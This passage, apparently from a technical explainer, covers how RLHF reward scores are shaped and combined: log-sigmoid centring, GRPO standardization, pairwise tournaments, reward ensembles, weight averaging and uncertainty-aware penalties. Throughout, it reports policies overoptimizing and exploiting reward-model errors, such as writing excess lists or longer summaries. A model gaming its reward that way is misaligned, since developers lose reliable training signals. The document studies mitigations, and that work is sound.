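With $\beta=1$, the exact solution to the RLHF objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)}$, where $u$ is the reward. If $u$ is $\log P(\text{good}\mid x,y)$, which equals $\log\sigma(\tilde r)$, this solution is the reference policy conditioned on the response being good. For other values of $\beta$, the solution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$.

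Training on the log-sigmoid instead of raw scores can make a large difference. Suppose people would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With $\beta=1$, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by 10, although few people would notice any difference between the two. Training on the log-sigmoid multiplies those odds by 1.01.

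Neither curve works properly without centring. In the earlier example of three training runs, run 2 scored every answer 3 points higher than run 1, which had no effect on the best policy. With an uncentred sigmoid, the gap between the best and worst answers is 0.61 in run 1 and 0.11 in run 2, so the arbitrary constant changes how strongly the policy learns. Wang and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid without centring gave worse results than the raw score.

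### What shaping did in experiments

Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF, each with 220 million parameters. They used these to train a small PaLM 2 policy with PPO at a range of KL coefficients. At every KL divergence from the starting policy, training on the centred log-sigmoid gave higher win rates than training on raw scores. This result held with two evaluators. The first was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it might share the smaller models' errors. The second was a PaLM 2 model that was prompted rather than trained on those comparisons.

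Shaping also reduced two patterns the policies had learned from the reward models. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores wrote too many lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores repeatedly told people to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer.

The log-sigmoid also changes the result of adding two rewards together. Suppose people prefer answer A to the reference 90% of the time for helpfulness and 90% for harmlessness, and prefer answer B 45% and 99% of the time. The raw scores add up to the same total for both answers, because B's extra harmlessness makes up for its poor helpfulness. The sum of log-sigmoids is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good in both ways, if the two judgements are independent. That probability is 0.81 for A and 0.45 for B, so with $\beta=1$ training favours A by a factor of 1.8. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, adding the shaped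 rewards produced more answers that beat the starting policy's median on both measures, with both best-of-n and PPO.

Fu and colleagues compared more transformations, using PPO to train Gemma2-2B on UltraFeedback prompts for one epoch. The reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. DeepSeek-V3 judged the trained policies on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares their answers with the starting policy's and adjusts for length, and MT-Bench grades conversations out of 10.

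| Reward used in PPO | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 1.51 |
| Clipping around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Centred log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw score ruined the policy. It responded to a request for slides on chip design in aerospace with a meaningless string of technical and cosmic phrases. Almost any restraint on the score would look good against a baseline this poor, so the table provides little evidence about runs that were already stable.

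Scaling by the running minimum and maximum subtracts the lowest score so far and divides by the range, so at any moment it is linear. It did nearly as well as the sigmoid, which suggests that the shape of the curve isn't the main reason for the improvement. Both methods limit the reward to a range of 1, which makes the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward, and Fu and colleagues found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. A fair test of the curve would compare policies at the same KL divergence, as Wang and colleagues did. The curve may matter more in longer training, because in a second epoch the win rate fell with the running minimum and maximum but held steady with the sigmoid.

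Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so the developer has more time to stop training. They attribute this to bounded rewards being easier for the value function to predict. They also prove that the variance of the return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, but with their $\gamma$ of 0.999 that limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much.

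Their comparison of algorithms is better evidence. On HH-RLHF, they trained Gemma2-2B with A2C, another algorithm that uses a value function. The final win rate was about 74% with the sigmoid and 40% with raw scores. The sigmoid made less difference with GRPO, which has no value function. The final win rates with the sigmoid and raw scores were 62% and 52% on Llama-3.1-8B, and 81% and 84% on Qwen3-4B-Base.

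### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

For a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, with scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, GRPO gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every prompt updates of about the same size, whatever the scale of its scores.

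Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01 become the same advantages if $\varepsilon$ is negligible. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person would prefer the best answer in the second group to the worst 50.7% of the time, but the policy still gets a full-sized update. If retraining the reward model with another seed typically moves centred scores by 0.05, the seed largely determines the order of the answers in the second group, and another seed could have produced an equally large update in the opposite direction.

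Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the KL penalty when scores are nearly tied. If the standardized scores were a fixed reward and $\beta$ were 1, training would multiply the odds of the best answer relative to the worst by 15 in both groups. With the raw scores, it would multiply those odds by 20 in the first group and 1.03 in the second.

The division can also undo part of what the sigmoid achieves. Centred scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2 fall on the flat part of the curve, so the sigmoid turns them into 0.993, 0.982, 0.953 and 0.881. Under PPO, gaps this small would produce small updates, and training would slow down as intended. GRPO rescales them to advantages of 0.94, 0.68, 0.01 and −1.63. The top two answers are still closer together than they would be without the sigmoid, but the update is just as large. This may be another reason why Fu and colleagues saw less benefit under GRPO.

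### Dr. GRPO and DAPO

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes the division for a different reason: with right-or-wrong rewards, it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems, so training no longer maximizes average accuracy. The researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by it multiplies the problem's updates by 2 if $p$ is 0.5, and by about 10 if $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99. The paper proposes Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean without dividing and also removes a step that adjusts for answer length.

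Extra weight on hard problems can be useful, since a rare correct answer is worth learning from. The extra weight is more worrying with a learned reward, where a small standard deviation may only mean that the reward model can't distinguish between the answers. This fits the earlier finding that removing the division helped mainly with a Bradley-Terry reward model.

A direct comparison of GRPO and Dr. GRPO gave mixed results. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to write research reports, which a 72-billion-parameter judge graded. The untrained policy scored 32.1 on their benchmark. When the judge gave each report one overall grade, GRPO reached 38.6 after one epoch but fell back to its starting score after two, while Dr. GRPO rose from 36.0 to 37.4. When the judge graded each report on several criteria, GRPO stayed ahead, scoring 41.2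 to Dr. GRPO's 37.5 after two epochs. Dr. GRPO also changes the length adjustment, so the division by the standard deviation may not account for all of the difference.

*DAPO* (2025) deals with groups in which every answer gets the same reward. Its developers trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems, sampling 16 answers to each. The policy would have learned nothing from groups that were all right or all wrong, so the developers dropped those groups and kept sampling until mixed groups filled the batch.

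This filter almost never removes groups scored by a learned reward model, because the scores are hardly ever exactly equal. A group of 16 equally bad answers might score between −3.02 and −2.98, pass the filter and receive full-sized advantages. A developer would have to drop groups whose spread is below some threshold, and seed disagreement is a reasonable guide for setting that threshold.

### Does standardization make low reward variance harmless?

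Because GRPO enlarges small gaps, a developer who uses it might conclude that low reward variance no longer slows training.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation is correct when the ranking is right and only the scale is wrong. For example, Razin and colleagues' compressed gold reward multiplied the scores on half of the prompts by 0.001. The standard deviation within each of those groups shrinks by the same factor, so dividing by it restores the original advantages, unless $\varepsilon$ is too large relative to the smaller standard deviation.

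Razin and colleagues ran GRPO with a different reward. They repeated their experiment with four published reward models and three policies of about 1 billion parameters. Each table cell gives the gain in gold reward, then the gain in the reward model's own score.

| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.067 / 0.229 | 0.281 / 0.522 | 0.159 / 0.283 |
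| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.131 / 0.296 | 0.290 / 0.514 | 0.150 / 0.230 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.101 / 0.430 | 0.274 / 0.796 | 0.139 / 0.336 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.080 / 0.477 | 0.279 / 1.028 | 0.140 / 0.498 |

RM-Gemma-2B, which has the highest reward variance for all three policies, again produced the largest rise in its own score. The GRPO runs sampled only two answers per prompt, and standardizing two scores always gives +1 and −1, so the size of the gap between them couldn't have affected the updates. The larger rise is therefore not proof that variance still speeds up training under GRPO. A more likely explanation is that the same change in the policy produces a larger rise in score when a reward model's scores are widely spread.

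Higher reward variance did not go with higher gold reward. Across the four reward models, the correlation between the two was −0.82 for Pythia-1B, −0.81 for Llama-3.2-1B and −0.09 for the instruction-tuned Llama. Four reward models are too few to show that high variance does harm. All four had at least moderate variance, so the experiment can't show whether GRPO makes very low variance harmless.

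It clearly doesn't in two cases. The first is when the small gaps are mostly noise. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had a judge grade the same group of answers many times, and found that an answer's grade varied between repeats about as much as grades varied between answers. The paper argues that this gets worse as the policy improves, because its answers become more alike and their grades fall into a narrow range.

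Suppose the real differences in quality and the judge's errors both have a standard deviation of 1. Half of the variance in the grades is then noise. If the standard deviation of the real differences falls to 0.1 and the errors stay the same, 99% of the variance is noise, but GRPO's advantages are as large as before because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the grades. Removing that division would shrink the updates by only 29%, because the errors remain and the standard deviation of the grades falls only from 1.41 to 1.00.

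The other case is when good answers are rare. Suppose the policy gives a good answer 1% of the time, and the algorithm samples eight answers per prompt. About 92% of groups contain only bad answers. The policy learns nothing from these groups if the reward is exact, but with a learned reward model it gets full-sized updates based on meaningless differences between bad answers.

Standardization helps with the other 8%. In the two-answer policy described earlier, it raises the average push towards the good answer from 0.009 to 0.026. But it can't create a good answer that the policy didn't sample, so a few demonstrations would still help more than any rescaling.

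### Turning grades and verdicts into scores

Judges that give whole-number grades create many ties. If four answers all get a 4, every advantage is zero. If one of them gets a 5 instead, its advantage under GRPO is 1.73 and the others get −0.58. A single grade point therefore turns no update into a large one. Earlier evidence showed that even good judges depart from their usual grade about a quarter of the time. At that rate, at least one answer in a group of eight equally good ones would get an unusual grade 90% of the time.

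Asking the judge to compare two answers avoids these ties, but GRPO needs a score for each answer. Zhang and colleagues describe several ways to get one. All of them show the judge each pair in both orders and add its grades, which cancels any preference for the answer that comes first.

- **Round robin.** Every answer meets every other, and its score is the share of comparisons it wins. With 16 answers this takes 120 comparisons.
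- **Comparison with an anchor.** The policy writes one answer by always choosing the most likely next token, and the judge compares every other answer with it. This takes 15 comparisons, but two answers that both beat the anchor easily may be hard to separate.
- **Seeded elimination.** The anchor comparisons give a provisional ranking, which pairs the strongest answer with the weakest, and so on. Winners advance, and an answer's final rank depends mainly on how far it gets. This takes another 15 comparisons, for a total of 30.

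Seeding prevents the two best answers from meeting early. If eight answers are paired at random, the second best has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round, and it then ties with the worst even if the judge makes no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report that seeded elimination estimated advantages almost as accurately as the round robin, and that policies trained this way did better at travel planning, research reports and creative writing than those trained on single grades.

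*Tournament-GRPO* uses random pairing instead and repeats the tournament up to eight times. It gives an answer a point for each round it wins, then rescales the points to run from 0 to 1. The best of ten versions scored 55.1 after two epochs, compared with 50.6 for a round robin and 41.2 for GRPO with grades on several criteria. But the ten versions averaged 51.8, barely better than the round robin, and the worst scored 46.0. More repeats didn't consistently help. The model that judged the tournaments also graded the final test, so some of the gain may come from learning what that model scores highly.

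Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained reward models that write a critique and then choose the better of two answers. Rewarding only correct choices can reward lucky guesses, so they also rewarded critiques that matched those written by people. They converted each reward model's choices into scores with Zhang and colleagues' double-elimination tournament, then used the scores to train a 7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps of GRPO. Averaged over four judges, the policy trained with their reward model won 52.3% of comparisons with the one trained with the ordinary reward model, and lost 39.4%. Both policies used the same tournament, so this is evidence for their reward model but doesn't show whether the tournament helped.

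Tournaments also have the same weakness as group standardization. A ranking of four answers without ties always gives GRPO the same four advantages, whether the best answer is much better than the worst or only slightly better. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes a remedy that splits each group into random pairs and has the judge compare each pair in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, the method leaves both answers out of the update. This removes many near-ties, but it doesn't catch a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

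### Matching the transformation to the fault

The right choice depends on what is wrong with the scores and on the algorithm.

| Fault in the scores | Suitable transformation | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary level for each prompt | Subtract a reference score or the group's mean | Little, if the reference is typical |
| Overall scale too large or small for the KL coefficient | Divide all scores by one fixed number | Differences in scale between tasks remain |
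| A few extreme scores | Clip at a fixed ceiling and floor | Ties among the best answers |
| High scores that are unreliable | Centre, then apply a sigmoid or log-sigmoid | Group standardization enlarges the flattened gaps |
| Correct rankings with gaps that are too small on some prompts | Divide by the group's standard deviation | Near-ties and noise get full-sized updates |
| Coarse or crowded grades | Compare answers in pairs, dropping inconsistent verdicts | More judging, and no information about the size of the gap |

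Centring scores on a reference has no effect under GRPO unless a nonlinear function is then applied to them, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean anyway. Whitening the batch before GRPO is also redundant.

None of these steps corrects a wrong ranking. In the earlier example, run 3 scored answers A to D as 0, 1, 2 and −1, although the true scores were 2, 1, 0 and −1. Standardizing the group gives A an advantage of −0.45 and C an advantage of 1.34. Clipping could at most make A and C tie, and a sigmoid would only bring them closer. The policy would still learn to prefer C to A or, if they tie, learn no preference between them. Correcting the order requires information that isn't in these scores, such as new labels or scores from other training runs.

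## Training with an estimate of the reward's uncertainty

Scores from reward models trained in other runs can show where a reward model's ranking is unreliable, which rescaling its own scores cannot do. A developer can turn these scores into a predictive reward distribution, the range of rewards that an answer might deserve, and use it to make training more cautious. This helps with errors that differ between reward models but does little about errors they all share, which the policy can still exploit.

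### Four sources of a reward distribution

The most direct method is to train an ensemble of several reward models, score each answer with all of them, and treat the spread of the scores as the uncertainty. Five reward models take about five times as much compute to train and to run as one.

Several heads on one network use much less compute than separate networks, because the network processes each answer only once, but the heads share any error in how the network represents the answer.

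A single reward model can also predict a distribution directly, by giving a mean and a variance or several quantiles. Suppose people have rated answers numerically. To predict the quantile $\tau$ of an answer's rating $z$, training minimizes

$$\ell_\tau(z,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(z-q) & \text{if } z\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-z) & \text{if } z<q.\end{cases}$$

With $\tau=0.9$, the loss is nine times as large when the prediction $q$ is a point too low as when it is a point too high, so the average loss is smallest when 90% of ratings fall below $q$. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) applies this method to reward models and proposes using the predicted distribution for risk-aware training, which accounts for how bad an answer might be as well as how good it is on average.

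Predicted quantiles can be miscalibrated: an interval meant to contain 80% of ratings might contain only 60%. Conformal prediction corrects this, usually by measuring how far each held-out rating falls outside its predicted interval, then widening every interval by just enough to reach 80% coverage. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) combines this correction with a version of GRPO that gives unreliable rewards less weight. It reports better calibration and less exploitation of the reward model on three preference datasets. But the usual coverage guarantee applies only to answers like the held-out ones, and training moves the policy away from those.

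The fourth source is a language model judge that outputs a probability that the answer is correct. This probability needs calibrating before it can serve as a reward.

### Limited data and real disagreement

A reward can be uncertain because the reward model has seen too little data or because people disagree about which answer is better. Suppose three out of five labelers prefer answer A to answer B. The estimated preference rate is 60%, with a standard error of about 22 percentage points. If 600 out of 1,000 prefer A, the estimate is the same, but the standard error falls to about 1.5 points. The extra labels remove most of the uncertainty about the rate but don't reduce the disagreement between people.

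Methods of estimating a reward's uncertainty differ in which kind of uncertainty they measure. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, links heads that output a normal distribution to ambiguity in human judgements, and Bayesian reward models, which learn a distribution over their own weights, to the model's uncertainty about what it has learned. Ensembles also measure the model's uncertainty. With enough data, every member would give the same score to an answer that people disagree about, so the ensemble's estimate of uncertainty would be close to zero. A head that outputs a normal distribution can learn that people disagree about poems, but nothing forces it to predict a high variance for a kind of answer missing from its training data.

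*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) deals with disagreement caused by what it calls hidden context, which is information that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive. For example, some labelers might judge helpfulness and others harmlessness, while the reward model receives only their choices. An ordinary reward model combines both groups' judgments into one score. Distributional preference learning instead estimates a distribution of values for each answer, which can reveal the hidden context and lets the developer avoid answers that some people would find very bad.

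Learning such a distribution from comparisons is harder than learning it from ratings. One approach assumes that the values of two answers follow independent normal distributions with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and standard deviations $s_1,s_2$. The probability that a person prefers the first is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose A and B both have a mean of 0, but A is divisive, with a standard deviation of 3, while B's is 1. People choose each of them half the time, so that comparison can't reveal the difference. A third answer, C, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, beats B 92% of the time but beats A only 74% of the time. The model therefore needs comparisons with several other answers, or with similar ones, to tell a divisive answer from a mediocre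 one. Even then it can't determine the overall scale, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

If the reward is uncertain because data are scarce, the developer can collect more labels, and caution makes sense until they arrive. More labels won't help if people disagree, so the developer then has to decide whose preferences matter and how much to avoid answers that a minority dislikes. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures both kinds of uncertainty, using disagreement within an ensemble and variance among annotators, and reduces the reward for either. This is reasonable for safety questions, but for fiction it could favour stories that nobody dislikes over ones that many people love but some dislike.

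### Turning the distribution into one reward

Training needs a single reward for each answer. The simplest choice is the mean of the distribution. More cautious choices are the lowest score in the ensemble and the mean minus the standard deviation. Suppose one answer has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The first answer gets the higher reward if training uses the mean, but the second gets the higher reward, 2.2 compared with 1.0, if training uses the mean minus the standard deviation.

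The three training runs from the first section show how caution can help or hurt. Runs 1 and 2 ranked the answers A, B, C, D, while run 3 swapped A and C. The table combines the scores from all three runs after centring each run. The last two rows give the average gold reward of the exact solution to the RLHF objective with $\beta=1$, the first assuming run 1 is right and the second assuming run 3 is right. The untrained policy's average gold reward is 0.5 in both cases.

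| | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.11 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.17 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.78 |
| D | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Gold reward if run 1 is right | 1.13 | 1.49 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Gold reward if run 3 is right | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

Using the minimum favours B, whose score doesn't depend on the seed, so the result is the same whichever run is right. But if the majority, runs 1 and 2, is right, the policy gives up much of the improvement available from A. Using the median means relying entirely on the majority, which is best if those runs are right and harmful if they are not.

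Centring is essential because the arbitrary constant in run 2 would otherwise inflate every standard deviation, and the mean minus the standard deviation would rank C above A. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this problem during training by adding a small penalty on the square of the sum of each pair's scores. This pulls the scores towards zero and gives all the reward models roughly the same level.

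Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of these rules from one formula. The cautious version sets the reward to

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr],$$

where the average is over the reward distribution and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. If the distribution is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, this equals $m-s^2/2\beta$. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, the formula gives the lowest possible reward. With $\beta=1$, the two answers with means of 3 and 2.5 get rewards of 1.0 and 2.46. With $\beta=10$, they get 2.8 and almost 2.5, so the order reverses. The formula also has an optimistic version with both minus signs removed, which favours uncertain answers. The mathematics alone doesn't tell a developer to be cautious.

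*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty-aware reward models, notes that some methods penalize uncertain samples and others filter them out. If an uncertain answer has an advantage of 2, the policy learns nothing from it when it is filtered out, and halving its weight reduces the advantage to 1. A large enough penalty on its reward makes the advantage negative, so the policy learns to avoid the answer.

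Multiplying the reward by a reliability weight is riskier. A weight of 0.5 raises an uncertain answer's reward from −4 to −2, so uncertainty makes a bad answer look better. This method works only if a reward of zero has a fixed meaning, which is usually not the case in a Bradley-Terry reward model.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also applies caution to best-of-n: it subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each answer's score, then returns the answer with the highest result. The uncertainty estimator was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the experiments also used harder mathematics and a general reasoning benchmark. These additional tests are useful because the estimator is most needed on unfamiliar answers.

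### Why similar reward models help little

Averaging removes errors only to the extent that they differ. Suppose $K$ reward models have errors with the same variance $v$, and any two have errors with correlation $c$. The variance of the average error is

$$v\left(c+\frac{1-c}{K}\right).$$

With five models and a correlation of 0.8, this is 84% of the variance of a single model's error. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 36%. Adding more models to the first ensemble could never bring the figure below 80%. (This is a correlation between errors. The correlation between scores in the seed measurements also reflects real differences in quality, on which good reward models should agree.)

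Correlated errors also make the ensemble's uncertainty estimate too small. The expected variance between the members' scores is $v(1-c)$. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of their scores is about 45% of a single model's typical error, while the typical error of their average is 92% of it. With a correlation of 0.2, these figures are 89% and 60%. Subtracting the standard deviation therefore gives less protection when the reward models are more alike.

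Eisenstein and colleagues combined the T5 reward models from their seed measurements into ensembles of five, whose members differed either in the pretraining seed or only in the fine-tuning seed. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with the 3-billion-parameter models beat the starting policy this often, according to a larger reward model:

| Reward model used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Five models with different pretraining, averaged | 90.0% |
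| Five models with different fine-tuning, averaged | 87.3% |
| One model, on average | 85.3% |

Ensembles with different pretraining gained more than twice as much as those with different fine-tuning, consistent with the correlation formula. A separate language-model judge rated both kinds of ensemble above single models on summaries and in conversation. In its ratings, different pretraining had a significant advantage on summaries but not in conversation.

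The rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it. Taking the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation, did slightly better only with smaller reward models on summaries, and the minimum was worse overall.

In policy training, ensembles gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence. Overoptimization was most common with single reward models and least common with separately pretrained ensembles. The larger T5 reward model detected overoptimization with those ensembles only when their members were the smallest size, 220 million parameters. The separate judge, which was not trained on the same comparisons, detected more overoptimization.

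Ensembles helped only a little with factual accuracy in news summaries, and varying the reward models' pretraining helped hardly more than varying their fine-tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every reward model led the policy to the same easy strategy of writing shorter summaries.

### Errors that every member shares

In the same experiments, the policy also learned to exploit errors that all the ensemble's members shared. In conversation, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the comparison data were lists. After training with the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists, and training with each of three individual members had a similar effect. When the policy was trained for overall summary quality, its summaries doubled in length. They also copied more from the original post. The longest sequence of characters that appeared in both in the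 same order, though not necessarily side by side, doubled too. When the policy was trained for factual accuracy, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

The comparison data contained no visible preference for lists and only a slight one for longer summaries and copying. The reward models all extended these tendencies in the same direction, far beyond the data. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it for answers unlike the training examples.

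Subtracting the standard deviation doesn't correct an error that all the reward models share. Suppose five models give a response the same score, but all have learned to reward length, so 100 extra words raise their scores by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The average rises by 1.0 and the standard deviation by only 0.14. The mean minus the standard deviation still rises by 0.86, so the policy still learns to write more. The developer would have to subtract about seven standard deviations to cancel the effect, and a penalty that large would also block most real improvements.

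Better uncertainty estimates can't fully replace new data here. If lists are no better than paragraphs, the reward models can't learn this without comparisons between lists and paragraphs that have the same content.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble has to run every member on every answer. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *WARM* by combining several reward models into one. They start from the same pretrained language model and fine-tune it several times, changing the order of the data, the learning rate, the dropout rate and the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint. They then average each weight across the runs. Training still takes several runs, but scoring an answer takes no more compute than with a single reward model.

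Averaging the weights works here because the shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned models' weights close enough that networks with weights in between are also accurate. Averaging two arbitrary networks would usually produce a useless one. In tests on unfamiliar summaries, the averaged models were at least as accurate as the original models were on average, and about as accurate as an ensemble, with all differences under a percentage point.

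Averaging weights may also remove more errors than averaging scores. In a simplified linear model, Ramé and colleagues suppose that each run learns a feature with probability $p$. A large ensemble gives the feature a weight proportional to $p$, while averaging the weights gives it a weight proportional to $p^2$. The extra factor of $p$ appears because the feature must be in both the network's representation and its output layer. A feature that one run in five learns gets a weight of 0.2 in the ensemble and 0.04 in the averaged model, while a feature that every run learns keeps its full weight in both.

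This suggests that the averaged model should memorize fewer wrong labels, since different runs tend to memorize different ones. Ramé and colleagues tested this by reversing 25% of the training labels. The averaged model fitted the reversed labels less closely than the ensemble did and was slightly more accurate on unfamiliar summaries.

They then trained policies to summarize Reddit posts. A large language model supplied the preference labels and judged the final summaries. The best policy, trained with an average of six reward models, beat the starting policy 99.8% of the time and a policy trained with the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. Averaging ten reward models delayed overoptimization but didn't raise the peak, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate.

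These results are strong evidence against relying on a single reward model, but weaker evidence against ensembles. Because of compute limits, the only ensemble in the policy-training experiments had two models. Averaging two models' weights beat that ensemble, but no run compared six averaged models with an ensemble of six.

WARM also lacks two advantages of an ensemble. It produces one score, so the developer can't see where the original models disagreed. And it can't combine models with different pretraining, although such combinations gave the larger gains in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model favours long summaries, the averaged model probably will too.

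### A KL penalty that depends on variance

Instead of lowering the reward for uncertain answers, Banerjee and colleagues make it harder for the policy to move towards them. Ordinary PPO in their experiments maximizes the average of

$$\hat r(x,y)-\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\hat r$ is the mean of the ten reward heads described earlier. Their variance-aware version multiplies the logarithm by $\sigma^2(x,y)$, the variance of the ten scores. Raising the probability of an answer with a variance of 8 therefore costs eight times as much as raising that of an answer with a variance of 1.

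The researchers trained another 80 copies of GPT-2 this way, to compare with the 80 ordinary PPO policies described earlier. The average score was 0.34, not significantly different from the 0.31 for ordinary PPO, but the variance between policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012. As a result, the share of policies that scored below the starting policy fell from 29% to 5%.

If the policies' scores are normally distributed, both shares imply that the starting policy scored about 0.16, so each method gained about the same amount on average, though the variance-aware method did so more reliably.

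The cause is less certain. The heads' variances were mostly above 3 in the earlier measurements, so weighting by variance would also make the KL penalty several times stronger overall, and policies that stay closer to their starting point vary less. The equal averages are evidence against this explanation, because a stronger penalty usually reduces the gain, but the stronger penalty could also have prevented overoptimization. Training with a penalty that was equally strong overall but the same for every answer would show whether the variances themselves helped.

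Banerjee and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B with three language models as judges. Each judge gave an interval for the aesthetic value of a text, wider if people were more likely to disagree. Risk fell in all six combinations of model and judge, from 36% to 7% in the best case and from 48% to 41% in the combination where it remained highest.

These tests provide weaker evidence than the one with the reward heads. The researchers treated the middle of each interval as the true reward, then drew the training reward at random from the interval. The noise was therefore unbiased, and the method used its exact variance. A real judge might be confident and wrong about a whole class of texts, and these tests couldn't show whether the method would help in that case. The benefit also shrank when the intervals had more similar widths, as expected for a method that depends on differences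 in uncertainty.

The paper's formula for the best policy also contains a mistake, though the PPO experiments don't use it. It states that

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta\sigma^2(x,y)}\right).$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda(x)$ is needed to make the probabilities add up to 1. Including it and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta\sigma^2(x,y)}-1\right).$$

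The term with $\lambda(x)$ cancels as a common factor only when the variance is the same for every answer to a prompt.

The two formulas can give very different probabilities. If the starting policy gives two answers equally often, and they have equal rewards but variances of 1 and 4, then with $\beta=1$ the paper's formula gives the low-variance answer a probability of 90% when both rewards are 3, 50% when both are 0 and 10% when both are −3. But adding the same constant to both rewards shouldn't change the best policy. The corrected formula gives 74% in all three cases.

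With equal rewards, a normal KL penalty would keep the policy at 50%. The variance-weighted penalty moves it to 74% because, unlike an ordinary measure of distance, it becomes negative as the policy moves towards the low-variance answer. The method therefore favours the more certain answer even when its reward is no higher.

The paper's proof that its method reduces risk omits the same condition. The conclusion still holds with the condition restored, provided that no probability reaches zero. The proof also assumes that the errors are unbiased and independent between answers, and that their variance is known. Shared errors like those that produced the lists violate the first two assumptions.

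### Guarding against regret

Robust optimization assumes that the true rewards lie within some distance $\delta$ of the learned ones and looks for a policy that does well in the worst case. It does not estimate a separate uncertainty for each answer. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the usual definition of the worst case makes the policy too cautious.

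The standard method, distributionally robust optimization (DRO), maximizes the lowest expected reward that is possible given the errors in the scores. If the errors on a prompt can add up to at most $\delta$, the expected reward is lowest when the score of the policy's most likely answer is too high by $\delta$. DRO therefore maximizes the expected score minus $\delta$ times the probability of that answer. This penalizes the policy for concentrating on any answer, including the one with the best score.

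The alternative, distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO), minimizes the largest possible regret, which is how much less reward the policy gets than the best policy for the same true rewards. The worst case now adds $\delta$ to the reward of an answer that has a high score but a low probability under the policy. The policy that minimizes this regret therefore gives some probability to each answer that scores close to the top one.

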